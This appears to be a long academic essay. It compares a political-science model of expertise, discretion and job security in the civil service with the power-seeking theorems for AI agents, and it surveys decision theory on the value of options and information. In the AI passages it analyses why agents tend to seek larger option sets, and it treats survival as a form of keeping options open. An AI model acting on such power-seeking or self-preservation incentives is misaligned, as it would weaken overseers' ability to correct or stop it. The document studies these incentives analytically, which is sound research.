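The legislature would most like to have expert slackers. With D = 1, an expert with no views about policy could cancel every shock and deliver an outcome of 0, whereas an expert zealot leaves the legislature with an average loss of 1/3. Political scientists call this ideal neutral competence. The legislature can't get it in the model because the only reward for expertise is discretion, which neutral people don't value. Raising everyone's pay wouldn't help, because slackers would stay in the job without learning it.

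For zealots, write I(D) for their expected loss when informed, U(D) for their expected loss when uninformed, and V(D) = U(D) − I(D) for the value of learning. An expert zealot who stays gets r − I(D₂), where D₂ is the discretion that the legislature gives to experienced experts. One who leaves gets the higher wage w but has to live with the policies of a replacement. The replacement is a zealot with probability z, and Gailmard and Patty assume that this new zealot will learn the job too. Comparing the two gives the retention condition. An expert zealot tries to stay if

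U(D₁) − I(D₂) ≥ (w − r) + z × V(D₁).

The left side is how much better the outcome is for the zealot when they make policy themselves than when an uninformed recruit does. The right side is the pay they give up, plus the chance that the replacement would have been an expert anyway. Gailmard and Patty's inequality 3 is a simpler and slightly stricter version that replaces V(D₁) with c.

The decision to learn comes earlier and depends on both periods. Rearranging their inequality 5, a zealot becomes an expert if

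V(D₁) + ρ × [U(D₁) − I(D₂) − (w − r) − z × V(D₁)] ≥ c.

The first term is what expertise is worth in the first period. The expression in square brackets is the gain from staying, which is positive whenever the retention condition holds strictly. The zealot gets this gain only if they keep the job, so it is multiplied by ρ. This gives Proposition 1, which states that the most a zealot will pay for expertise rises with job security.

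In the three-shock example, suppose that 40% of recruits are zealots, outside jobs pay 0.05 more, expertise costs 0.7, and both D₁ and D₂ are 1. One period of expertise is worth 1/2 here, and at most 2/3 at any level of discretion, so no zealot would learn for the sake of a single period. The gain from staying is 1/2 − 0.05 − 0.2, or 1/4. The condition for learning becomes 1/2 + ρ/4 ≥ 0.7, so zealots learn only if ρ, their chance of keeping the job, is at least 80%.

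Zealots also have less reason to learn when there are more of them. Every zealot benefits from good policy, whoever makes it, so each is tempted to take the better-paid job and leave the work to a successor. If more than half the recruits in this example were zealots, none of them would learn, even if they were certain to keep the job.

Gailmard and Patty restrict c more tightly than the example does. They require c to be more than a zealot's entire expected loss when x = 0, which is 5/6 in the example, and less than twice that loss. No zealot in the example would pay 5/6. But if b were 1/10 instead of 1/2, the lower limit would be 0.7, and a zealot with complete job security would pay up to 0.96.

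The assumption about replacements is harder to accept. A zealot hired in the second period has only one period left, so becoming an expert is not worthwhile. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge this, and defend the assumption as an approximation to a game with no last period, in which every recruit has a future. The assumption also makes their conclusion harder to reach, because a zealot who expects a competent successor has less reason to stay.

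### The hold-up problem

Hold-up, in economics, occurs when someone makes an investment that is valuable only within one relationship, and the other party can then take away the benefit. Someone who foresees this may not invest at all. Officials face this problem because their expertise is largely specific to the job. Hold-up can occur even if the expertise loses only some of its value when the official leaves.

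An official can lose the benefit of expertise if the government dismisses them before they have recovered their investment, or keeps them but uses their knowledge for policies they dislike. In the three-shock example, a legislature that could learn the shock from its expert and then choose the policy itself would get an outcome of 0 every time. The expert's loss would then be 1/2, three times their loss when they choose the policy themselves with D = 1.

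Gailmard and Patty conclude that officials need both job security and discretion. Discretion makes the later years of the job worth having, but only for an official who hasn't been dismissed, and job security alone gives the official nothing to look forward to. They are therefore defending job security, which has many critics. It does weaken the usual incentives to work hard, but it also gives people who care about policy enough time to benefit from learning their jobs.

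### Clerkship and politicized competence

The legislature chooses discretion in its own interest each time, without committing in advance. Under Proposition 2, it grants no discretion if it expects no expertise, and if it expects zealots to learn, it gives an experienced expert at least as much discretion as a new recruit, who might be a slacker. In the example, the legislature's expected loss is 5/6 − z/2 if it gives a recruit D₁ = 1 and 2/3 if it gives none. It therefore gives recruits this discretion only if more than a third of them are zealots.

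Proposition 3 puts the two sides together. The equilibrium that the legislature likes best takes one of two forms:

- In a regime of clerkship, a term that Gailmard and Patty take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, nobody has any discretion, nobody becomes an expert, and everyone leaves after one period. Officials simply carry out the policy x = 0.
- Under politicized competence, zealots become experts and try to stay, slackers do neither, and experienced experts get the most discretion.

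Politicized competence is possible only if zealots find expertise worth acquiring and the legislature prefers informed policy despite the zealots' bias. With complete job security, the legislature in the example expects a total loss over the two periods of about 1.15 under politicized competence and 1.33 under clerkship.

Proposition 3 is not quite complete, because it sets a recruit's discretion at the level that is best for the legislature once zealots have decided to learn. The legislature moves first, so it can sometimes do better by offering a little more discretion to induce zealots to learn. Suppose that ρ is 0.7 in the example. Zealots will not learn if D₁ = 1, so the proposition predicts clerkship. If the legislature raised D₁ to 1.11, however, zealots would learn, and its total loss would be about 1.21 instead of 1.33.

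According to Proposition 4, clerkship results if job security is very low, if nearly all recruits are zealots, if b is very far from 0, if government pay is far below outside pay, or if expertise is very hard to acquire. It also results if the shock hardly varies, because there is little to learn. So a legislature may reasonably prefer clerks to expert agencies for simple tasks, or for policies that mainly redistribute money.

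Discretion also works even if the legislature cannot tell who is an expert. Because the government pays less, the only people who stay are zealots who have learned the job, so the legislature can give discretion to everyone who stays. A bonus wouldn't work here, because the legislature wouldn't know whom to pay.

### Pay, promotion and skills that sell

*Learning While Governing* (Gailmard and Patty, 2013) extended the argument to a wider range of institutions. It covers how officials acquire information, how they share it with Congress and the president, and how agencies get it from the industries they regulate. According to a review by Tummers (2014), the book challenges the usual view of accountability, in which officials should decide as politicians would if they had the same information. This view suggests making officials easy to fire and limiting their discretion. But if officials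 acquire their information on the job, both measures reduce how much they learn.

The 2007 model leaves out bonuses and careers, but *Public Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) includes pay and promotion. Recruits start as clerks, and those whose expertise meets a published standard become managers. Managers look for policy projects and recommend them to a politically appointed boss. Zealots get satisfaction from the projects they bring about, but only while they hold the job, so they would get none from a successor's projects after leaving.

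Some agencies teach skills that few other employers want, such as air traffic control. These agencies can set a manager's wage that attracts only zealots. In one of Cameron and colleagues' numerical examples, promotion raises pay by about 0.07 but requires training that costs about 0.20. Slackers therefore remain clerks. Zealots expect about 0.13 worth of satisfaction from the manager's job, which is just enough to make up the difference.

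Other agencies teach skills that private employers pay for, such as bank supervision or antitrust law. Slackers in these agencies become experts because expertise leads to a well-paid private job, and they leave once they have been promoted. Zealots stay for less than the outside wage because they value the work. The conclusion that slackers never learn therefore depends on expertise having little outside value. Gailmard and Patty allow outside wages to rise with expertise, but not by enough to make slackers want it. That assumption may be unrealistic for some jobs. For example, in *A foot out the door*, Bolton and McCrain (2023) include policy expertise gained in federal jobs among the factors behind officials' moves into lobbying.

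Two parts of the US Treasury illustrate the difference. Cameron and colleagues report that 4.6% of employees left the Office of Public Debt in 2011, compared with 8.7% at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which employs bank examiners. Many examiners leave in their first ten years, around the time they pass an exam that proves their skills to private employers. This pattern fits the model, but we would expect examiners with good outside offers to leave more often even if none of them cared about policy.

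Promotion standards also depend on politics. The more the boss disagrees with the managers, the more often the boss checks their projects independently, and the less the boss is willing to give up for their expertise. The promotion standard therefore falls, and managers become less competent as political control increases.

In a more recent model, job security has value even if officials learn nothing. Alexander and Holloway (2026) wrote *Fire At Will* in response to Schedule F, a plan to reclassify many US civil servants so that a president can dismiss them more easily. They treat competence as fixed and ask when officials will make an effort. Officials who expect a new administration to fire them for belonging to the other party have no reason to try, so protection from dismissal becomes more attractive as their share grows. If protected agencies are found to perform better, greater effort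 could explain the finding as well as greater expertise could.

### Evidence from real agencies

Researchers can observe who leaves an agency much more easily than who has become an expert, and most of the evidence is about leaving. *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service* (Bertelli and Lewis, 2013) uses a 2007–2008 survey of US federal executives. About 34% of those contacted responded, and the main analysis covers 1,220 career officials. The survey asked how likely they were to leave within a year, how much influence career staff and political appointees had over policy, and whether the expertise their job required could be gained only by working in their agency.

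About 30% of all respondents expected to leave. The rate was three to six percentage points lower among executives who agreed that the expertise could be gained only in their agency. It was also four points lower in agencies where career staff had relatively high influence (one standard deviation above the average) than in those where they had relatively little (one below). These effects go in the direction that the retention condition implies, but they are modest compared with the effect of being eligible to retire, which raised the rate by 26 points.

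The results also support Cameron and colleagues' distinction. Each step up the four-point scale of agency-specific expertise lowered executives' chance of expecting to leave by eight percentage points when they saw no outside jobs for people like them, but raised it by one or two points when such jobs were plentiful. Bertelli and Lewis suggest that people who master their agency's peculiarities tend to have skills that other employers want too.

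The survey cannot show why anyone had learned their job. Bertelli and Lewis point out that the experts might be zealots or might have responded to other incentives. They found that executives who had joined to support an agency's mission were more likely than most to stress learning on the job, as we would expect of zealots. But the question was about what the job required rather than what the respondent knew, and people who say they will leave often don't.

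Personnel records avoid this last problem. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied federal careers from 1988 to 2011 and found a largely stable civil service. Elections affected departures most among senior staff in agencies whose views differed from the president's. We would expect these staff to lose the most influence under a new president, so their departures are consistent with the idea that influence had kept them there. But the new administration may also have pushed them out.

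Florida is closer to an experiment, because it reduced job security for some officials and not others. In July 2001, the state removed protection against dismissal from more than 16,000 mid-level posts. Goehring (2025), in *Bureaucratic Departures After Civil Service Rollbacks*, followed 171,354 state employees month by month and found that departures among those affected did not rise in the first few quarters. They did rise in parts of late 2002 and 2003. In the Department of Education, officials without protection were about five times as likely to leave in the month before the governor took control of the department. Goehring attributes this to reorganization.

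This is consistent with Gailmard and Patty's model, which does not predict that experts will quit when their jobs become less secure. The retention condition doesn't contain ρ, because an official who has already acquired expertise loses nothing by trying to stay, even if the chance of success is small. Lower job security should instead discourage new recruits from acquiring expertise, which departure records don't measure.

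There is less evidence on learning itself. In *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, Moynihan reports that public managers who face politicization are less likely to invest in expertise. The model predicts this effect, but politicization may threaten both job security and discretion, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Moynihan also describes how the US Post Office improved after civil service rules were introduced, because fewer staff left, especially in election years. But workers gain experience just by staying longer, so this improvement could have happened without anyone learning in return for discretion.

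Officials may have other reasons to learn. Tummers suggests that people who don't care about policy might still acquire expertise because their colleagues expect it. If so, some slackers would become experts even without a market for their skills, and a legislature could get expertise without giving up as much control. We could test this by giving some officials more discretion and seeing whether only those who care about policy respond by learning more.

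## Which assumptions do the two theories share?

In both theories, a menu is worth the value of its best option in each possible case, averaged over all the cases. The cases are reward functions for POWER and shocks for an expert official. Neither Turner and colleagues nor Gailmard and Patty make this comparison, but it follows from their definitions.

### Matching the two frameworks

| | Power-seeking theorems | Delegation model |
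|---|---|---|
| Option | A visit distribution | A policy x |
| Menu | All visit distributions available from a state | The interval from −D to D |
| What varies | The reward function | The shock ω |
| Plan | A rule that picks a visit distribution for each reward function | A decision rule that picks a policy for each shock |
| Average payoff if the choice can fit the case | POWER | Expected payoff of an informed official |
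| Average payoff if it cannot | Value of the best single visit distribution under average rewards | Expected payoff of an uninformed official |

Gailmard and Patty define an informed official's payoff as the highest expected payoff from any decision rule that keeps x between −D and D. An uninformed official has to use the same x for every shock. A state's visit distributions limit the robot's rules just as D limits the official's.

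In Turner and colleagues' version of POWER for imperfect agents, the counterpart of an uninformed official is an agent that acts at random. This agent behaves the same way whatever its reward function, so it gets only the average reward.

The two models share a formula but give different numbers, because each room in the examples of POWER has its own independent reward, while a single shock in the delegation model determines the value of every x.

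### The expectation of a maximum

Write u(m, θ) for the payoff from option m in case θ, where θ is a reward function or a shock. The choice an agent makes in one case doesn't limit its choice in another, so the best rule simply picks the best option in every case. Its expected payoff is

E[max u(m, θ)],

where the maximum is over the options on the menu and the expectation is over the cases.

Adding an option to the menu cannot lower the maximum in any case, so it cannot lower the average maximum either. The average may stay the same, and both theories place an upper limit on it. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the expected reward of the best state in the environment. An official can do no better than hit their ideal point every time, so more discretion doesn't help them once D is large enough to allow that.

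An agent that has to choose before it knows θ gets the maximum expectation, max E[u(m, θ)]. The difference between the two is the option value:

option value = E[max u(m, θ)] − max E[u(m, θ)].

This is never negative, because the best option in each case is at least as good as any option fixed in advance. It is zero if one option is best in every case.

If the rewards of k rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected maximum is k/(k + 1), and each room has an expected reward of 1/2. The option value is the difference, k/(k + 1) − 1/2, which is 0 for one room, 1/6 for two and 1/4 for three. The official's option value is the value of learning, which rose from 0 at D = 0 to 2/3 at D = 3/2 in the three-shock example.

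Both sequences start at zero because information is worth nothing to an agent with only one option. Gailmard and Patty prove that expertise has no value at D = 0, where the only possible decision rule sets x = 0 for every shock. Similarly, knowing its rewards would not change where a robot with one room goes.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

A robot in an MDP knows its own reward function, but an observer may not. POWER therefore averages over reward functions, and Turner and colleagues suggest reading the distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". In the delegation model, an official knows their own ideal point but not the shock, so the average is over shocks and describes what the official expects.

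This affects how much an agent would pay for a larger menu. Suppose a robot can enter one room and we offer to unlock a second, again with uniform rewards. The average gain is 1/6, but half the robots prefer the first room and would pay nothing, while the other half would gain 1/3 on average. An official who has not yet seen the shock would pay up to the average gain. A robot would do so only if it did not yet know its goal, for example because its owner had not yet assigned it a task.

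Economists have studied both kinds of uncertainty. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. Someone may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish and to one that serves only steak. They would have no reason to if they already knew which dish they would want. Kreps showed that people with such preferences behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

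*Models of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2011) uses an expected maximum to model people who know their tastes but expect to learn about the world. The official is in the same position as the tenant in the paper's example, who can buy a flat now or pay another month's rent and learn more about it, such as whether there are schools nearby. If two people agree on what the flat is worth today, the one who expects to be better informed by the end of the month will pay more to delay the decision.

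Choices between menus may not show which kind of uncertainty an agent has, or even how likely it thinks each case is. According to Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, standard models of uncertain tastes cannot separate tastes from beliefs. This is because, in the formula, tripling all the rewards under one goal has the same effect on the ranking of menus as making that goal three times as likely relative to the others. Similarly, a reward function with larger numbers counts for more in the average that defines POWER, even though tripling all its rewards would not change what the robot does.

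We could avoid the mismatch by treating the shock as a state of the world. The official then faces an MDP with a single reward function, fixed by the ideal point b. A decision rule is a policy of that MDP, with its own visit distribution. But the official's expected payoff is now the optimal value for one goal, so we would also have to average over ideal points to get anything like POWER. On this reading, the official wants discretion because it helps with one goal, whether or not it would help with others.

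### Nested menus and permuted menus

An official with D = 3/2 can choose any policy in the interval available with D = 1, and some outside it. So an informed official never does worse with more discretion. This holds for any ideal point and any distribution of shocks, because we only compare each official with the same official choosing from a smaller interval.

The robot in the hall with two doors has a harder choice, because the room on the left is not among the rooms on the right. A robot that likes the left room best does worse by going right, so no argument could show that every robot prefers the right door. The theorems therefore have to swap states and count how many reward functions favour each door.

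Nested menus are a special case of this method in which the swap leaves every state where it is. Turner and colleagues use this case in their example of POWER-seeking as a detour, where an agent in one state can reach every long-run option available from the other. The proof then shows that no reward function favours the smaller menu.

When menus do not overlap, the majority of reward functions favoring the larger menu can also differ from one comparison to the next. Turner and colleagues note that the reward functions that rank a second state above a first need not be the same ones that rank a third above the second. Suppose a robot compares separate menus of one, two and three rooms, and each of the six rooms has a different reward. The best room on the two-room menu beats the one-room menu in two thirds of the possible arrangements of rewards, and the best room on the three-room menu beats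 the best on the two-room menu in three fifths. But only one third of arrangements rank all three menus in order of size. If each larger menu included all the rooms on the smaller ones, no arrangement would give a larger menu a worse best room.

Discretion intervals are nested because Gailmard and Patty centre all of them on 0. Suppose instead that an official could choose between two posts, one with policies from −1 to 1 and the other with policies from 2 to 6. The second interval is twice as wide, but in the three-shock example an expert with an ideal point of 1/2 would always set x = 2 in that post and miss the ideal point by 3/2 on average, compared with 1/6 in the first post. An expert with an ideal point of 4 would never miss in the second post and would miss by 3 on average in the first. To predict which post an official with unknown views would choose, we would need to count ideal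 points much as the theorems count reward functions.

Some standard examples of power also involve nested menus. Tarsney argues that survival is roughly one of them, if an agent that stays alive could produce the same lottery over outcomes as its own death by doing nothing. Free information is another, because an agent that learns something can still act as if it had not, so learning never removes a lottery from its menu. Gailmard and Patty use the same reasoning to prove that expertise cannot make an official's policy choices worse, since the constant rules are a subset of all decision rules. Tarsney relates the result to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

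### What happens when the assumptions fail?

Both sets of results rely on four assumptions in their basic form:

- Agents maximise expected utility.
- Their goals do not change.
- Options cost nothing to hold.
- Agents care only about outcomes (and, in the official's case, pay and effort).

The claim about free information depends heavily on the assumption of expected utility. Expected utility requires independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions should not change their ranking. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that anyone who violates independence will avoid information in some situations.

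Suppose someone prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so these preferences violate independence. Now give this person a 25% chance of getting to choose between the $3,000 and the gamble. If they have to decide in advance, they pick the gamble, which gives them a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. If they first learn that they will get to choose, they will take the $3,000. In advance, that plan gives them a 25% chance of $3,000, which they like less. They would therefore rather not find out, and an official with such preferences might turn down expertise even if it were free.

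The preference for larger menus is more robust. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that any preference that never ranks a menu below one of its subsets could also belong to an extreme pessimist, who values a menu by its best option in the worst case. Adding an option cannot lower the value of the best option in any case, so it cannot lower the worst-case value.

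The theorems can allow for an agent that makes mistakes, but its choices must still depend on its goal. Turner and Tadepalli's result does not apply to what they call a "stubborn" rule, which picks the same outcome whatever the goal. Similarly, an official who always sets x = 0 would gain nothing from discretion.

Mistakes can make a larger menu worse. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers a robot that decides how many actions to make available to a person. Each of the k actions achieves a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The menu's score is the logarithm of the sum, over the k goals, of this probability raised to a power ζ. When ζ is above 1, the score penalises unreliable choices, and the best number of actions is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

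With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. Before taking the logarithm, six actions score 2.13, twenty score 1.57, and a hundred score 0.48, less than the 1 scored by a single action. The result requires both the penalty and the mistakes, because with ζ = 1 the score would keep rising with k.

**Stable goals.** Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change. If utilities can change, a larger menu can help an agent's future self do things that the present self dislikes. Suppose an official wants an outcome of 1/2 today but knows that next year they will want 3. With unlimited discretion and full information, they would bring about 3 every time and miss today's target by 5/2. With no discretion, they would miss it by an average of only 5/6 in the three-shock example, so by today's standards they should ask for no discretion next year.

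The preference for flexibility can fail when an agent judges its later choices by its present goals. Changing tastes alone do not cause this failure. The people in Kreps's model do not know what they will want, but they value a menu by how well it will serve their later tastes.

Both theories assume that an agent loses nothing by keeping options open once it has them, although it may have to give something up to get them. A robot may have to give up reward on the way to a room, and an official who stays in government gives up w − r in pay. If keeping each room open reduced its reward by 0.06, a robot that did not yet know its rewards would do best with three rooms, because the third adds 1/12 to the expected maximum and the fourth only 1/20.

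The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that if we define power as an ability with no drawbacks, it is useful by definition and the result is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also show when an agent will accept some loss or risk to get a larger set of options. But they don't show how large a loss it will accept, which depends on the agent's goals.

**Only outcomes matter.** Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. A strong enough dislike could outweigh any benefit, so no kind of power would attract every agent. Tarsney suggests power might still attract most agents, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it. This argument is weaker for officials, since we often know something about them. An official who thinks unelected people should not make policy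 may not want discretion, even if they would use it well.

An agent might also care about the options it failed to choose. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) defines the value of a menu as the agent's expected payoff from it, minus K times the shortfall from what a fully informed agent would expect. For an uninformed agent, this shortfall equals the option value. In the three-shock example with D = 1, an uninformed official expects a loss of 2/3 and an expert expects a loss of 1/6, so the uninformed official's penalty is K/2. With D = 0, the expected loss is 5/6 and there is no penalty, because an expert could do no better. If K is greater than 1/3, the uninformed official therefore prefers no discretion. An expert never incurs the penalty and still prefers D = 1.

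## Do more options make an agent more willing to learn?

Extra options never hurt an agent that maximises expected utility, but they can make it less willing to learn. If one of the new options is a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing, the agent may take it instead of learning. The power-seeking theorems don't cover this effect, because their agents already know which option is best for them.

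### Good's theorem

Suppose someone offers us a bet on a card lying face down. The bet costs $10 and returns $45 if the card is a jack, queen or king. Twelve of the 52 cards are, so the bet makes an average profit of $0.38. Now suppose that 20 of the cards have a mark on the back, and that only four of those 20 are jacks, queens or kings. If we look at the back first, we can refuse the bet when there is a mark, since it would lose $1 on average, and accept it when there isn't, since it would gain $1.25 on average. Looking first raises our average profit to $0.77.

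In 1931, the philosopher Janina Hosiasson asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. In her example, the chance that a marked card is a court card is 3/13 relative to the whole pack and 1/5 relative to the marked cards, and both figures are correct. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), A. J. Ayer raised the same problem in 1957 and I. J. Good answered it in a three-page note, but Hosiasson, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had given similar arguments earlier.

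In Good's proof, an agent can choose an act j now, or make an observation first and choose afterwards. Write f(j, k) for the probability of observing result k, multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. Then:

- an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, and expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k);
- an agent that does not look must use one act for every result, and expects maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

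The difference is the same as the agent's option value, except that an observation may leave the agent partly uncertain. It is therefore never negative, and it is positive unless one act is best whatever the result. In the card example, accepting the bet contributes −$0.38 from marked cards and $0.77 from unmarked ones, and refusing contributes nothing.

### When learning has a cost

Good attached a condition to the result: "provided that the cost is negligible". Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, says the conclusion is plainly false without the assumptions behind the proof. One assumption is that gathering information doesn't change the outcomes of the available acts. For example, an agency that could count fish only by killing them would violate this assumption, and might do better not to count.

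Tarsney's argument that free information never removes a lottery from an agent's menu also stops working once learning isn't free. If we pay $0.50 to look at the card and then accept the bet anyway, we end up $0.50 poorer than if we had accepted it straight away. The original lottery is no longer available after we look, so we can't say that the menu after looking includes the menu before. Tarsney concedes that information is almost never literally free, and treats the result as a useful idealisation.

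An agent that can learn at cost c should do so if the option value of its menu is at least c. Option value is the expected maximum payoff minus the maximum expected payoff, and a new option can raise both. If it raises the maximum expected payoff by more, the agent has less reason to learn.

For example, suppose we can also take a sure $1 instead of betting. Without looking, we would take the $1. After looking, we would bet on an unmarked card and take the $1 otherwise, for an average of $1.15. The new option makes us better off whether or not we look, but it reduces the value of looking from $0.38 to $0.15. If looking costs $0.20, we would look only if the $1 were not available.

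POWER is an expected maximum, so it captures only the first part of this calculation. In the earlier example of a robot choosing among k rooms, each extra room increased the option value. But this was because every room had the same expected reward, so a robot that didn't know its rewards gained nothing from extra rooms.

Turner and colleagues calculate what is optimal for an agent that can work out its best policy without effort. Even their version of POWER for imperfect agents treats an agent's knowledge as given, rather than as something it decides to acquire. They leave to future work the step from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn. Their theorems can therefore show that an agent tends to prefer one set of options to another, but not whether it would make the effort to learn how to use the options it prefers.

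### Removing the safe choice

A principal who wants an expert may therefore do better to offer fewer options. Let the outcome again be y = x + ω, where ω is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. This time the legislature and the agency both want an outcome of 0, and each one's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0. They agree on policy, so if the agency already knew ω, the legislature would let it choose any x. But learning ω takes effort, and the agency has to do all of it even though the legislature also benefits.

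| Policies the agency may choose | Loss if uninformed | Loss if informed | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| From −1/2 to 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Any policy | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Any except those strictly between −1/2 and 1/2 | 11/12 | 1/12 | 5/6 |
| Any except those strictly between −1 and 1 | 5/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

The first three menus grow outwards from 0, like the discretion intervals in Gailmard and Patty's model. Learning becomes more valuable as the menu grows because an uninformed agency chooses 0 from all three.

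The last two menus have a gap in the middle, which hurts an uninformed agency more than an informed one. With the smaller gap, an uninformed agency has to choose something like x = 1/2. The outcome is then −1/2, 1/2 or 3/2, and its average squared distance from 0 is 11/12. An informed agency needs the missing policies only when ω is 0, which happens a third of the time.

Suppose that learning ω costs 3/4. If the agency can choose any policy, learning is worth 2/3, so it stays uninformed and each side loses 2/3. With the smaller gap, learning is worth 5/6, so the agency learns. The legislature's loss falls to 1/12, while the agency's total loss, including the cost of learning, rises to 5/6. Like any agent, the agency would rather have the full menu, even though it would then not learn ω.

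The best width for the gap depends on the cost of learning. If the legislature removes every policy strictly between −g and g, where g is at most 1, an uninformed agency loses 2/3 + g² and an informed one loses g²/3, so learning is worth 2/3 + 2g²/3. If learning costs 3/4, a g of about 0.35 is just enough to make the agency learn, and it reduces the legislature's loss to 1/24. If learning costs less than 2/3, the agency will learn without a gap, and adding one only makes policy worse. If learning costs more than 4/3, no gap that leaves −1 and 1 available will make the agency learn.

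### Szalay's result

*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) studies the same problem with a continuous range of states. The principal and agent agree on the best action in every state. The agent chooses how much effort to put into an experiment, which reveals either the state or nothing. The principal cannot see the effort or the result, and cannot motivate the agent with bonuses. The agent puts in too little effort because it ignores what the principal would gain.

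Szalay proves that the best menu includes every action except, in some cases, a symmetric interval around the action that is best without information. An agent that knows the state already does as well as possible with a free choice, so the principal can increase the reward for learning only by making an uninformed agent worse off. An uninformed agent never chooses extreme actions, so banning them would only stop an informed agent from using them when they are needed.

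A wider gap always increases effort, but the extra effort may not be worth the worse decisions that follow when an experiment fails. For example, suppose that a probability e of success costs the agent e²/2, and that knowing the state is worth 1 to the principal and α to the agent. With a free choice, the agent sets e = α, as long as α is below 1. The principal has to take the agent's losses into account as well, since otherwise the agent would not accept the job. A small gap is then worthwhile if

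α > (1 − α)(1 + α),

which holds when α is above about 0.62. The left side reflects the benefit of extra effort, and the right side reflects the harm to both parties when the experiment fails. An agent with α = 0.5 fails half the time, so a gap does more harm than good. An agent with α of 1 or more always succeeds and doesn't need the extra push. Bans are therefore most useful for agents that already care a good deal about the decision.

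Banning an action can also make an agent learn and still be a bad idea. Szalay illustrates this with three states in a row and one action suited to each. Both parties lose nothing if the action fits the state, 4 if it is one step off and 16 if it is two steps off. The outer states each have probability 3/8 and the middle one has probability 1/4. Learning the state reduces the expected loss by 3 when all three actions are available and by 6 when the middle one is banned.

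If learning costs 5, banning the middle action makes the agent learn. The principal's expected loss falls from 3 to 1, but the agent's total loss rises from 3 to 6, so the principal gains too little to compensate the agent. In this example, the ban can make both better off only if learning costs between 3 and 4.

Szalay suggests this is one reason judges have to acquit or convict. A judge who could choose a compromise verdict would have less reason to study the evidence carefully. The paper does not test this, and courts may have other reasons for avoiding compromise verdicts. The argument also requires the ban on the middle option to hold after an agent has failed to learn anything, when both the principal and the agent would prefer to lift it. Szalay therefore applies the argument only where the principal cannot easily change the rules, as with laws that stay the same from one trial to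 the next.

### A cap and a gap

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) uses a similar model, but its agent always wants a somewhat higher decision than the principal does. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the principal's ideal decision equals the state, the agent's ideal is 0.1 higher, and each one's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their ideal. If the agent already knew the state, the principal would need only to cap decisions at 0.9. The agent would choose 0.9 whenever the state is above 0.8, and 0.9 is the principal's best single decision for those states.

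When the agent has to learn the state and its bias is small, the best menu has a cap and also a gap around the choice the agent would like best if it learned nothing, which is 0.6 here. An uninformed agent is indifferent between the two ends of the gap. Ball and Gao also find that the cap should be higher than for an agent that is already informed, because an agent that can act on news of a very high state has more reason to look for it.

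In the example, the principal encourages learning by removing some middle decisions and allowing higher ones. If the agent can choose any decision from 0.1 to 0.9, learning is worth about 0.081 to it. Removing the decisions between 0.5 and 0.7 raises this to 0.090, and also raising the cap to 1 brings it to 0.092. The best sizes for the gap and the cap depend on the cost of effort.

If the agent's bias is large, allowing decisions above its uninformed favourite may harm the principal too much. The best menu may then be a single interval that ends below that favourite. In either case, the principal rules out the decision the agent would prefer if it learned nothing.

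Ball and Gao also describe a menu that consists of an interval of decisions and a single decision so high that both sides consider it too high in every state. This menu can be best when information is very costly. The agent chooses the extreme decision only after learning that the state is very high. Having that option makes learning more attractive, and this benefit can outweigh the harm from the excessive decisions.

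### Can a smaller menu make all information more valuable?

Szalay's principal knows the agent's starting belief and how the agent can learn. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2026) instead asks which changes to a menu raise the value of information, or at least never lower it, for every starting belief and every kind of information.

The answer depends on the agent's value function, which gives the expected payoff of the best available action at each belief. Information replaces one belief with a spread of possible beliefs, so it is worth more when this function curves upwards more strongly. Whitmeyer proves that information becomes more valuable in every case if and only if the new value function minus the old one is convex. Under the same condition, and for a broad class of learning costs, the agent never has to choose strictly less information than before.

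Adding one action to a finite menu meets this test only if the new action is "refining", meaning it replaces just one existing action over some range of beliefs. Whitmeyer gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple break or a displaced break. At first the doctor can do nothing or apply a cast. Surgery is worthwhile only when the doctor is fairly sure the bone is displaced, so it replaces just one existing option. A programme of gentle exercises is a compromise that replaces both over some range of beliefs. A doctor who thinks a sprain and a break equally likely might prescribe the exercises straight away, and would then have no use for a diagnostic test that only slightly changed those odds.

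Removing actions from a finite menu almost always makes some information less valuable at some starting belief. This happens whenever the agent loses an action that was uniquely best at some belief and keeps another such action.

This is consistent with Szalay's result, which answers a different question. Szalay's principal can design the ban for a particular starting belief and a particular way of learning. With a different agent, the same ban may make learning less valuable. Suppose the agency in the squared-loss example already knows that ω is not 1, and thinks −1 and 0 equally likely. Its best uninformed choice is x = −1/2, which the ban on policies strictly between −1/2 and 1/2 still allows. But if it learns that ω is 0, it can no longer choose 0. The ban therefore halves the value of learning, from 1/4 to 1/8.

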